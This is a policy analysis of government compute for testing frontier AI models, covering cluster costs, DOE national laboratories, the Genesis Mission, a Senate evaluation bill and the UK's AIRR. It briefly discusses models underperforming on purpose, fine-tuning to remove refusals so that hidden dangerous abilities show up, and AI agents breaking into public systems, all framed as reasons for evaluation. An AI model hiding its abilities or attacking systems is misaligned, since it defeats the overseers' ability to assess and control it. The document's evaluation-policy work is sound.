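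A government-oriented cluster of this size already exists. In 2024 MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for US agencies, announced a machine with 248 H100s in Ashburn, Virginia. MITRE's *Federal AI Sandbox* (2024) gives the cost as $20 million, or about $81,000 per GPU including storage and networking. At that rate 512 GPUs would cost about $41 million. MITRE built the machine for agencies to develop AI applications, but the hardware would also suit testing frontier models.

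Renting 512 GPUs for a year at $2 to $3 per GPU per hour would cost $9 million to $13.5 million. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an Epoch AI analysis by You, puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A year of the testing cluster would cost about as much as Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure every two to three hours.

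### Fine-tuning to find hidden abilities

A model that refuses to help with an attack may still be capable of carrying one out. A tester can check by fine-tuning it on examples of similar tasks, which may remove the refusal, and then running the test again. The same method can help when a model performs badly on purpose, although a failure after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability.

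The compute needed depends on the size of the model and of the training data. A standard approximation is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, two to run the model and four to work out how to change the weights. Fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, on a billion tokens, or several thousand books, would take about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, but real training runs reach only part of that speed. At 35 percent of it, the job would take about 1,900 GPU-hours, or just under four hours on 512 GPUs.

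Memory is a tighter constraint than speed. During training, the chips must store the weights, the planned change to each weight and a running record of past changes. At a typical 16 bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 405B needs 6.5 terabytes, which fills about 81 H100s. A 128-GPU cluster could therefore fine-tune only one copy at a time. Testers often use methods that need less memory because they train only a small set of added weights, but a thorough tester would want to know whether full fine-tuning brings out more of the model's abilities.

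Testers would also have to repeat the fine-tuning, because one fine-tuned version is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could achieve. Twenty variants of the model above, each with its own data or settings, would take about three days on 512 GPUs. Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded, also needs compute for the attempts. Ten thousand attempts at a million tokens each would add about 2,800 GPU-hours if each GPU generated 1,000 tokens a second. All of this would still fit on the cluster in the CAISI+ memo unless the model is far larger than Llama, and companies do not usually publish the size of their frontier models.

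### Training models from scratch

Training a frontier model takes far more compute. A cluster of 512 H100-class GPUs running at 35 percent of peak speed performs about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 5.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 18 years.

| Cluster | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|
| 512 H100-class GPUs | 17.7 years |
| 5,448 H100-class GPUs | 20 months |
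| 100,000 H100-class GPUs | 33 days |
| 100,000 newer GPUs, each about 2.5 times as fast | 13 days |

Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer, has 5,448 GPUs. A testing cluster of a few hundred GPUs would be too small to build a model on this scale in any useful time, so a government that bought such a cluster could credibly say it was not joining an AI race.

That is less clear for machines ten times larger, because frontier models need less compute than outsiders assumed. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the count covers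 reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training. A commenter there points out that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of the models.

A training run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations would take about six months on 5,448 GPUs. That is slow by company standards but feasible, so even a public machine of this size is large enough to raise the concern about repurposing. backslashN similarly concludes that international agreements become harder to enforce if a cluster too small to attract inspectors can train a dangerous model.

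However, a final training run is only a small part of the compute needed to compete. At $2 to $3 per GPU-hour, 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $160 million to $240 million, about 2 percent of what Anthropic spent on compute in a single quarter. The rest goes on work such as serving customers, running experiments and training other models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute, which it wants the public to be able to track over time. A government with one large machine and no research programme on that scale might copy an existing frontier model but would struggle to get ahead of the companies.

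Safety researchers rarely need models that large. They might train one model on ordinary data and another on the same data with some harmful material removed, then compare them. Training OpenAI's GPT-3, a leading model in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations, which 512 H100s could do in about 20 days. Training ten experimental models at 10²³ operations each would take 65 days on the same chips and six days on Isambard-AI.

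Training experiments have no obvious upper limit on compute. A trait that appears in a small model may not appear in a large one, or may take a different form, so researchers can always make a reasonable case for a bigger experiment. Evaluation and fine-tuning have a natural limit because there are only so many tasks and models to test. A government that wants to keep a safety cluster from growing beyond its purpose would have to set the limit on training experiments itself.

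### When an API is enough

Most testers send prompts through an API, which lets outside software use a model on its developer's servers. If the developer grants access and either pays for the compute or charges for it, a government may seem to need no compute of its own.

For ordinary evaluations, the objection is largely right. All the models in the AISI study were closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the most demanding research on test-time compute did not require AISI to have the weights. Paying by the token also need not cost much more than renting chips. At an assumed average of $1 per million tokens, the 39 billion tokens in the example above would cost $39,000, compared with $22,000 to $33,000 for the GPUs. AISI's median run against the Zero Energy network cost $168.

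Other tests require more than an API normally offers.

| Work | Is an API enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets and agent tasks, including simulated cyberattacks | Yes, if the developer permits long runs and turns off safeguards | The tester needs only the model's answers and actions |
| Fine-tuning on data the developer may see | Sometimes | The developer has to offer it, and can filter the data or limit the method |
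| Fine-tuning to find out what a thief could do with stolen weights | No | A thief would face no filters or limits |
| Reading or changing a model's internal calculations | No, unless the developer builds special tools | An ordinary API returns only text |
| Tests that use secret data, such as nuclear weapons design | No | The questions would pass through the developer's servers |
| Open-weight models | Often, since cloud firms host many of them | A tester who wants to alter the model or keep the test private must host it |

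The case for government-controlled compute is strongest for work that takes fewer GPU-hours. Long agent runs use the most tokens, but a tester can usually do them through an API. Fine-tuning and internal analysis need the model's weights but run on a modest cluster. Exceptions include an agent test on classified material, which would need both the weights and many tokens.

A developer can cut off API access partway through a test, or retire an old version of a model that testers want to compare with a new one. Keeping a copy of the weights on a government machine would avoid both problems, if the developer agreed to provide one. The developer might refuse if it thought the machine was insecure.

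The hard part of hosting model weights is security. In mid-2025 the CAISI+ memo, citing the policy consultancy Gladstone AI, said that the government would need new research before it could build a suitable site. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), however, says that engineers could build a secure centre now with proven technology. Its design divides the system into isolated parts, uses links that carry data in only one direction, and relies on mathematical proofs that critical components behave as intended. The centre would be for running models, so it would suit evaluations better than large-scale training.

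A different arrangement could let testers examine a model without the tester and developer having to trust each other. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from Oxford, proposes a data centre that all parties to an agreement have checked and that can run computations without revealing the private data behind them. Its main purpose is to let states confirm that others are keeping to limits on AI. In principle, a developer could also submit its weights and a tester its secret questions, and each would see only the result. The researchers think verification for data centres could be possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort, but it would first need special-purpose hardware, which has yet to be built and installed.

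## What do the US national laboratories have, and do they use it to test AI?

The US Department of Energy (DOE) already has far more hardware than AI testers need. Several of its 17 national laboratories run machines with thousands or tens of thousands of GPUs, and a cluster of 512 GPUs would be enough for most evaluations. The laboratories use these machines mainly for nuclear weapons research and science. They also test AI systems on a small scale, and the tests DOE describes in most detail concern AI for power grids.

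### Weapons machines and open-science machines

The laboratories' interest in computing began with nuclear weapons. Weapons designers at Los Alamos were among the first users of electronic computers in the 1940s, and the laboratories came to depend on them much more after the United States stopped its nuclear test explosions in 1992. Physicists now rely on simulations to judge whether ageing warheads would still work. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for the weapons, buys the machines for this. The *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 U.S. Senate bill, described NNSA's computing programme as critical to sustaining the stockpile.

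DOE's Office of Science runs a second group of machines for open research at Oak Ridge, Argonne and Lawrence Berkeley. Researchers from universities, companies and other laboratories apply for hours on them, and most publish their results. Only people with security clearances can use the classified weapons machines, which are on networks cut off from the internet.

AI testers could use both open and classified machines. An open machine suits tests of open-weight models, but it can't hold secret nuclear data. A classified machine can hold that data and is a safer place for a company's unreleased weights, but testers would have to compete with weapons scientists for computing time.

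| Machine and laboratory | Main AI chips | Owner or partner | Status | Permitted work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, Lawrence Livermore | 44,544 from AMD | NNSA | Running since late 2024 | Mainly classified weapons simulation |
| Venado, Los Alamos | 2,560 from Nvidia | NNSA | Running since 2024, classified since 2025 | National security science for three laboratories |
| Mission, Los Alamos | Nvidia's Vera Rubin, number not announced | NNSA | Full deployment due in 2027 or 2028 | Classified work |
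| Vision, Los Alamos | Nvidia's Vera Rubin, number not announced | NNSA | Full deployment due in 2027 or 2028 | Open research |
| Frontier, Oak Ridge | About 38,000 from AMD | Office of Science | Running | Open science |
| Lux, Oak Ridge | About 10,000 from AMD | Partnership with AMD | Planned start in early 2026 | Open science |
| Aurora, Argonne | About 64,000 from Intel | Office of Science | Running | Open science, including methods for training large models |
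| Equinox, Argonne | About 10,000 from Nvidia | Partnership with Oracle and Nvidia | Planned start in the first half of 2026 | Open science |
| Solstice, Argonne | 100,000 from Nvidia planned | Partnership with Oracle and Nvidia | Announced in October 2025 | Open science |

Lockwood, a commentator on supercomputing, gives matching figures for Lux and Equinox and calls both machines "modest". The chips differ in speed, so the counts are only roughly comparable, but 512 GPUs would be about 1 percent of El Capitan, 5 percent of Equinox and 20 percent of Venado. A round of cyber tests that needs 10,800 GPU-hours would occupy all of Venado for a little over four hours.

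Solstice is much larger. On the assumptions in the previous section, 100,000 newer GPUs could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks, so a government could use a machine of that size for its own AI project as well as for science.

DOE shares time on the newest machines with companies. When it announced the AMD partnership in October 2025, a DOE official said that the department would host the computers, the companies would supply the hardware and capital, and both sides would share the computing power. The Argonne machines also come from partnerships. DOE's slide deck *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026) shows all three on a timeline of planned systems but doesn't give the companies' share of the hours. That share could matter to testers because Oracle, one of the companies, also supplies much of OpenAI's compute.

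The partnerships were meant to deliver machines in months rather than the usual years. In July 2026, NNSA expected its first Vera Rubin server at Los Alamos that summer, for testing, and full deployment of Mission and Vision in 2027 and 2028 (NNSA 2026). A year earlier, it had planned to install a new AI machine for basic science at Los Alamos in 2026. If that machine was Vision, the project has slipped by at least a year.

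### How OpenAI's models reached a classified machine

Los Alamos began working with AI companies earlier than most of the federal government. In July 2024 the laboratory and OpenAI announced a joint study of how scientists could use AI safely in biology laboratories. That year it also inaugurated the Venado supercomputer, which spent its first year on unclassified work in fields such as materials, disease and the power grid. The laboratory planned from the start to move Venado to a secure network.

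OpenAI announced in January 2025 that it would put one of its o-series models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, on Venado. The laboratory moved the machine to a classified network that year, and in August NNSA (2025) announced that OpenAI's latest o-series models were running there. Thom Mason, the laboratory's director, called this the first use of these models for national security on a government computer of this kind.

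Researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three weapons laboratories, share Venado, which was the nineteenth-fastest supercomputer in the world at the time. The permitted work includes studying how plutonium ages and making sure there are effective guardrails against biological threats.

The model can't call OpenAI's servers from a classified network, so OpenAI must have let the laboratory run a copy of the weights, and it presumably can't read the prompts there. People who want a secure testing site have worried about whether any company would let a closed model run on a government machine, and this is direct evidence that at least one was willing to.

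The precedent is limited in two ways. OpenAI supplied the models for scientists to use, and it might be more reluctant to give weights to people whose job is to find faults or remove safeguards. NNSA's announcement doesn't include the terms of the arrangement. Also, someone has to bring each new model onto the isolated network, and the company decides which ones to provide and when. A testing body needs the newest model before its release, when the company has the most reason to keep it to itself.

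### The Genesis Mission

DOE's main AI programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order on 24 November 2025. It aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The order directed DOE to pick at least 20 challenges in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and semiconductors, and to build a platform that links the laboratories' data, computers and AI models. Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science, runs the mission. He told the American Institute of Physics that the mission's aim is better science and that AI is a tool for it.

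DOE chose 26 challenges, including fusion power, water forecasting and the clean-up of nuclear sites. The Institute for Progress (IFP) argues in *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* that this is too many. IFP points out that the Manhattan Project, to which the order compares Genesis, had one goal.

Genesis Mission awards give small teams $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months to show that AI improves a piece of research, and larger teams $6 million to $15 million over three years. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists 278 awards in July. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits 4. The teams also get access to commercial AI models and to the laboratories' computers. A second round in October added 12 large projects worth $159 million and brought the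 first-year total to 297, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026).

Companies have pledged much more than DOE has awarded, though not in cash. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that 11 companies promised $2.4 billion in tools and credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. Anthropic and Google are also contributing. The pledges will probably cost the companies less than $2.4 billion, since each can value its products at its own list prices. Microsoft's pledge consists of $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years and $20 million in engineering help, a total of $60 million according to *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026). These pledges are donations, so they don't count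 as government-controlled compute.

### Does Genesis take money from other research?

Some scientists fear that DOE is paying for Genesis out of the rest of its research budget. Gil rejects reports that his office is diverting funds (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

Genesis began with little money of its own. According to IFP, DOE awarded $320 million for the platform and offered another $294 million for work on the challenges, mostly from its regular annual appropriations. A 2025 spending law added $150 million for civilian AI-for-science work and $115 million for NNSA. So the critics are largely right about where the money came from. But IFP also notes that the challenges draw mostly on projects the laboratories already had, and to that extent DOE may have relabeled existing work without taking resources from other work.

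The White House's budget request for fiscal year 2027 is better evidence for the critics. FedScoop reports that the request would give a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum $1.2 billion to set up several AI supercomputers and cut the Office of Science's budget by 13 percent, to $7.1 billion. That cut is about $1.1 billion, nearly as much as the new office would get. AIP reports that, within the Office of Science, the request would cut the division that runs the open-science computers by only 1 percent but end funding for atmospheric system research.

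Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking* that both chambers of Congress rejected the $1.2 billion, and that a Senate draft would allow about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices. In late November DOE was still operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December. Gil told Wilkinson that funding limits the mission, and that it can't reach its intended scale unless Congress adopts it as its own.

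### How much of Genesis goes to testing AI?

As far as DOE's public documents show, very little of this work tests AI. Of the 21 topics in the call for proposals, 17 were fields of science and engineering and four were needs shared by several fields. The closest to AI safety was cybersecurity for scientific work that relies on AI. No topic covered whether a frontier model can help someone build a weapon or whether it deceives its operators. The large awards in October went to projects such as a digital twin (a detailed computer simulation) of a fusion device and a system for running particle accelerators.

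The consortium of laboratory teams that builds AI models for the platform does some evaluation. The Department of Energy slides list separate teams for model evaluation and for safety and security, alongside teams for data preparation, AI agents and "AI self improvement", but give no budget for any of them. A team that evaluates models for science will mostly check whether their answers are right, which is useful but different from looking for dangerous abilities.

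NNSA handles the security-focused challenges through a separate process and might fund classified testing that way. Testing frontier models for danger probably gets between zero and a few percent of the public Genesis money.

### The testing that does happen

The Department of Energy (DOE) has AI testbeds at seven laboratories. Despite the name, most of the work is on hardware. A laboratory installs an unusual chip, such as one of Cerebras's very large processors or a chip modelled on neurons, and researchers measure how fast and efficiently it runs scientific software. The department's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* gives their size as anything from a single processor to hundreds of servers.

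Laboratory staff also use the testbeds for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model or try to make it behave harmfully. DOE describes the testbeds as neutral ground that can hold sensitive data, including classified data, and offers them to other agencies. The risks DOE is concerned with include weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, so this is the kind of testing the policy reports ask for. But the description refers to CAISI as the US AI Safety Institute, its name until mid-2025, so it may be out of date. It also doesn't specify which models the laboratories have tested, how often, or what they found. Outsiders can tell that DOE is able to do this testing, but not how much of it DOE does.

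Two newer testbeds, both at Lawrence Livermore, are better described. DOE's Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response (CESER) focused first on the energy industry, because power companies are starting to use AI and an attacker could exploit it. CESER launched the Mjölnir testbed in April (CESER, 2026). A power company or software supplier uploads an AI model it uses to plan or manage the grid. The testbed attacks the model and measures how likely it is to behave unsafely or leak private data, and how well it keeps working when something fails. The attacks on each model are comparable, so a utility can compare two products before buying one.

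Mjölnir's successor, Stormbreaker, tests language models and agents. According to CESER's July announcement (CESER, 2026), the usual method gives many models the same fixed set of problems, so it changes only the model, but an agent's performance also depends on its instructions, its tools and the system it works in. Stormbreaker offers two other methods. In "configuration transfer", the tester changes one or more of these things and measures the effect. For example, an agent might fail to diagnose a fault at a substation when it can only read logs, but succeed when it can also query the equipment. In "limit discovery", the tester makes a scenario harder in steps until the agent fails.

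These methods apply to dangerous abilities as well as useful ones, and CESER wants operators to learn how well AI could help an attacker. Stormbreaker resembles AISI's mock company networks in that respect, but CESER built it for utilities and their suppliers, who want to know whether to deploy a system.

### Should DOE host AI evaluations?

The best argument for having DOE test AI is that some tests require classified information that few other civilian bodies are allowed to hold. To judge whether a model gives useful help with a nuclear weapon, the tester has to know which answers are correct, and that knowledge is classified. The weapons laboratories have cleared designers, secure buildings and computers approved for such data. Together, the 17 national laboratories employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, including biologists. CAISI has its own agreements for classified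 testing, but it would struggle to build up this expertise on a budget of tens of millions of dollars.

IFP advises DOE to concentrate on work where the government adds something that companies can't, such as classified research. Classified evaluation fits that advice. The platform DOE is building for Genesis would also help, because its planned services include inference, fine-tuning and secure enclaves (isolated parts of a computer that protect the data inside them).

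Keeping AI models at the national laboratories could deter theft, but it also brings security risks. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that a foreign state may think twice before trying to steal AI weights from a site that also holds nuclear secrets, because the US government could mistake the theft for an attack on its nuclear deterrent. The same confusion could turn ordinary industrial espionage into a crisis. CSIS also warns that the unclassified systems around the weapons networks are less well protected, and that every company or university that joins a shared platform gives an intruder another way in. A testing site on a sealed classified network would avoid much of this exposure, but one on the open-science cloud would not.

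The main objection to relying on DOE is that testing AI is not its job. Its open machines exist for science and its classified ones for the stockpile, so testers would be asking for hours that others already count on. INCITE, the largest programme for allocating time at Oak Ridge and Argonne, takes proposals once a year for work that starts the following January, which is too slow for a testing body that gets a model 30 days before its release. The laboratories do keep some hours back for urgent projects, so a simple answer is a standing allocation for testing. The 512 GPUs would be only a twentieth of Equinox. But DOE would have to grant the allocation and defend it each year against scientists with good proposals of their own.

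Buying a separate machine would avoid the queue, but DOE's purchasing is slow. A large system like Mission or Vision takes so long to arrive that the models it was meant to test may be several generations old by then. A few racks of standard servers would be quicker to get, and whether to buy or rent them is a question of cost that doesn't depend on DOE.

The labs' chips could also make testing harder. El Capitan and Frontier use AMD chips and Aurora uses Intel's, while Venado uses Nvidia's, for which most AI software was first written. A company that serves its model on one kind of chip may need weeks of engineering to run it well on another. A tester who ran the model badly might underrate it, particularly in long agent runs, where speed matters.

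DOE would also have a conflict of interest if it tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, because its flagship programme depends on free credits and models from those companies and the chip makers. Gil has said that partnerships matter because funding is short. A separate office with its own budget could reduce the conflict. CAISI has a similar problem because its department promotes AI exports.

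The argument for using DOE is strong when tests involve nuclear or other classified knowledge. It is much weaker for other tests, because most cyber and agent tests don't need clearances or a weapons laboratory.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) on 29 September 2025. The bill would make DOE responsible for evaluating advanced AI and give the secretary of energy 90 days to set up a programme to do so. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

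The bill would require every developer of an "advanced" system to take part. On request, the developer would have to hand over the system's code, training data, weights and details of how it was trained. Nobody could release such a system without complying, and the penalty would be at least $1 million for each day of violation. DOE would offer classified tests, use testers as skilled as real attackers, and report the results to the developer. Within 360 days it would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The programme would also draw up options for nationalisation if superintelligence seemed likely.

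This would remove the biggest weakness of the present arrangements, which is that testers see only what companies choose to show them. But the bill defines an advanced system as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models, even some at the frontier, fall below that line, so the programme would miss models that testers would most want to see. The secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress passed a resolution approving it.

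Some of the definitions are also too broad to be much use. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case where a system behaves contrary to its instructions, which would cover many ordinary software faults. The bill doesn't authorise any money or set aside a machine, so DOE would have to find the compute, secure space and staff within its existing budget, in competition with Genesis and everything else it funds.

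By contrast, the earlier 2024 bill mentioned above would have given a DOE programme $2.4 billion a year for five years to build AI systems and evaluate their risks, according to AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. Congress never passed the bill.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and had not reached a vote a year later. In September 2026 the two senators wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote, citing incidents in which groups of AI agents had broken into public websites and systems. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before the November elections, and that President Trump dismissed the need for regulation. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Separate Senate talks on a bipartisan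 AI safety bill had stalled by the end of September, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so unless both chambers pass the Hawley-Blumenthal bill before 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

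## What do national research resources offer, and who gets the time?

National research resources such as NAIRR usually give researchers free compute. DOE's open-science machines work similarly, but the newer schemes are specifically for AI. The UK's scheme is the easiest to study because its funders and operator publish the grant terms, application rules and some usage figures. It also guarantees time to a government testing body, AISI.

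### How the UK scheme works

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) consists of two university supercomputers. Isambard-AI, in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each of which combines an H100 GPU with a general-purpose processor. It cost £225 million and opened in July 2025. The smaller machine, in Cambridge, was originally Dawn, which had 1,024 Intel GPUs. Its replacement, Zenith, uses AMD chips.

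The Treasury funded Isambard-AI through a grant to the University of Bristol from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research. The grant's project description, the University of Bristol's *Schedule 4*, covers the chips, site, electricity, security and staff until December 2029. It set a target of September 2024 for the full machine, which opened about nine months late. The build was still quick, taking under 18 months according to the University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer* (2025), when supercomputers often take three to five years.

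The university's supercomputing centre, BriCS, runs the machine but doesn't choose who uses it. According to BriCS's *Applying for Access*, the centre can't extend a project's end date. Most users apply to UKRI and its parent department, now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Start-ups can apply to Sovereign AI, a government unit that invests in AI companies. The university has a small allocation for its own academics, and AISI has a separate track.

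The table combines BriCS's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* with the start-up figure from the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. The last column uses the same illustrative rental price as before, $2 to $3 per GPU-hour.

| Route | Who can use it | GPU-hours | Rental value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | First-time users and people testing code | Up to 10,000 within 3 months | Up to $30,000 |
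| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized UK companies | Up to 20,000 within 3 months | Up to $60,000 |
| AI Open Access | Universities, companies and public bodies | 50,000 to 1.4 million over 6 or 12 months | $100,000 to $4.2 million |
| Sovereign AI | Start-ups the government backs | Up to 1 million | Up to $3 million |
| AISI | AISI, for its own work | No published figure | Unknown |

UKRI considers Gateway and Rapid Access applications as they arrive, but applicants for large awards compete in calls with a deadline. The UK government's *AI open access call*, which closed in July 2026, offered up to 8 million GPU-hours, enough for 160 of the smallest awards or five of the largest. That is about a sixth of what Isambard-AI could deliver in a year of running continuously.

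UKRI first checks that each applicant is eligible. The applicants then review up to five of one another's proposals each, and UKRI rejects anyone who fails to do the reviews. It assigns proposals so that nobody can improve their own ranking by marking a rival down. The proposals fall into three tiers by score. The top tier gets hours first, and the middle tier gets what remains. If there aren't enough hours for everyone in a tier, a partial lottery decides who gets them. UKRI and the department make the final decision. The first projects could start on 24 August, about five weeks after the deadline.

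Companies must pay part of their project costs themselves. Compute can cover at most 70 percent of a small firm's project costs for early research and 45 percent for work closer to a product. The government may pause any project when an urgent national need arises, so it could in principle free up compute for an emergency test.

On the assumptions used earlier for evaluations and training, a Gateway award would cover roughly one round of long cyber evaluations, and the largest open award could train a model with about six times the compute used to train GPT-3. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* describes a team that used 50,000 GPU-hours to build more than 600 financial forecasting models, and a group that used over half a million to train language models for Welsh, Irish, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish.

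The university describes a medical start-up, Prima Mente, training a model with 100 billion weights on 80 trillion tokens, with access to a million GPU-hours. These figures are hard to reconcile, because by the standard approximation one full pass over that much data would take about 38 million GPU-hours, most of the machine's capacity for a year. The model may use only part of its weights for each token, or the 80 trillion tokens may be the size of the whole data collection, not the amount used in training.

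### AISI's share

AISI had a claim on Isambard-AI before the machine was built. The University of Bristol's *Schedule 1*, an extract from the grant terms, puts AI safety research first among the machine's purposes and names AISI's predecessor, the Frontier Model Taskforce, as a user. *Isambard IAM and Cybersecurity*, a set of slides from April (Williams and Alam, 2024), lists AISI among the bodies through which users would get time.

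The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) made this a guarantee. AISI gets a dedicated track for evaluating models, attacking them to find weaknesses and studying frontier risks, and it decides how to use the time. It doesn't have to pass peer review, win a lottery or wait for the next call for applications, which is a large advantage when a company gives it access to a new model for 30 days.

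The roadmap doesn't give the size of AISI's share of Isambard-AI, which matters because AISI could do much more with a tenth of the machine than with a hundredth. For scale, 512 GPUs, the upper end of the CAISI+ memo's estimate, would be a little over 9 percent of it.

Security rules limit what AISI can run there. The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* forbid work classified above OFFICIAL, the lowest of the UK's three levels. Users may handle material marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE if they add their own protection. The university can also halt a program to protect the system or other users. AISI may have negotiated different terms, but it would still share a university machine with more than 4,000 other people.

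Simon McIntosh-Smith, director of the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, said on the centre's podcast *Node to Node* in mid-2026 that attacks exploiting old bugs in supercomputer software used to appear very rarely and now appear almost weekly. They have increased because AI can find bugs that people had missed for decades. This makes Isambard-AI a poor place for nuclear secrets or a company's unreleased weights, though it is still a good place to train experimental models and test open-weight ones.

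### What the expansion would add

The roadmap commits over £1 billion to increase AIRR's capacity twentyfold, from 21 "AI exaFLOPS" in 2025 to 420 by 2030. An exaFLOPS is a billion billion operations a second, and "AI" means the government counts simple 8-bit operations. On the same count, 420 exaFLOPS is about what 106,000 H100s provide.

Little of this had arrived by spring 2026. That April, the minister Narayan's written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gave the same number of chips for each machine as at the launch. The first step was in Cambridge, where the government spent £36 million to raise the centre's computing power sixfold, according to insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026). Zenith has since replaced Dawn and takes Gateway projects.

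Most of the spending comes late, with annual investment due to pass £300 million only in 2029. The plan also depends on falling prices. Isambard-AI cost about £11 million per exaFLOPS, and the expansion has about £2.5 million for each exaFLOPS it adds. Prices could plausibly fall that far over five years, but delays or a chip shortage could easily leave the plan short of its target.

The government intends to combine its own supercomputers with rented cloud capacity and to have private partners design, build and possibly operate some of the machines. AISI's position would then depend on the contracts.

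### The US pilot

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the NAIRR pilot in January 2024. Besides the federal computers and cloud credits already mentioned, the pilot offers software and access to models that companies donate. Nagar and Eaves count 26 corporate and non-profit partners. At the launch, Nvidia pledged $30 million in technology and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. The pilot owns no single large machine. Researchers apply for a particular resource, so one project may get hours on a supercomputer and another may get credits from a cloud company.

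The NAIRR pilot had about 5,000 H100s in total, almost the same as Isambard-AI, though the US has five times the UK's population. The number of chips is a better comparison than the published speeds. Nagar and Eaves put NAIRR at 3.77 exaFLOPS and the UK government puts AIRR at 21, but the American figure appears to count more demanding 16-bit operations.

NAIRR also has a weaker legal and financial basis. The pilot began without its own law and with far less than the $2.6 billion in the federal task force's plan. The CREATE AI Act, a bill to establish NAIRR permanently, was introduced in 2023 but did not pass, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025. That year NSF also invited bids to run a permanent operations centre. Without a law, agencies can stop contributing when their budgets tighten, and companies can stop when their pledges run out.

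NSF made safe and trustworthy AI one of the pilot's first priority topics, alongside health and the environment. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and the social effects of AI. But a priority topic only helps an applicant compete, and the credits pay for using OpenAI's models. Neither gives CAISI a block of computing time to use as it likes, which AISI has in the UK.

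### Europe, Canada, India and California

Unlike the British scheme, the European one shares its machines across borders. EuroHPC has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027, and the AI factories programme planned nine new supercomputers to triple EuroHPC's AI capacity. Each of the planned gigafactories would be about as large as all of AIRR in 2030.

In December 2024, Canada announced a compute strategy worth up to C$2 billion. It divides the money between public supercomputers, support for private data centres, and a fund that helps smaller companies pay for commercial compute, which the government does not control.

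By mid-2025 the IndiaAI Mission offered access to more than 34,000 GPUs, about six times as many as Isambard-AI has. Private cloud companies own the chips, and the government covers up to 40 percent of an eligible user's bill. This reaches many users at low cost, but a testing body would rent chips on the same terms as other subsidised users.

California has not yet built its planned public cluster, CalCompute. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets up a group to design the cluster and report by 1 January 2027. The law makes the development of safe AI part of the cluster's purpose, which is unusual for a public compute scheme. Nagar and Eaves criticised the bill for leaving all the specifics to a later study, and the legislature will also need to fund any construction.

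### How much of the time goes to safety?

The UK government has moved away from Isambard-AI's original purpose. The 2023 grant was for research that helps reduce frontier risks, "particularly AI safety", and for academic work more broadly. The first research call, the government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), gave priority to fundamental AI research, biosciences, materials, and defence and national security. The 2026 open access call gave priority to scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion, materials, medicine and quantum technology.

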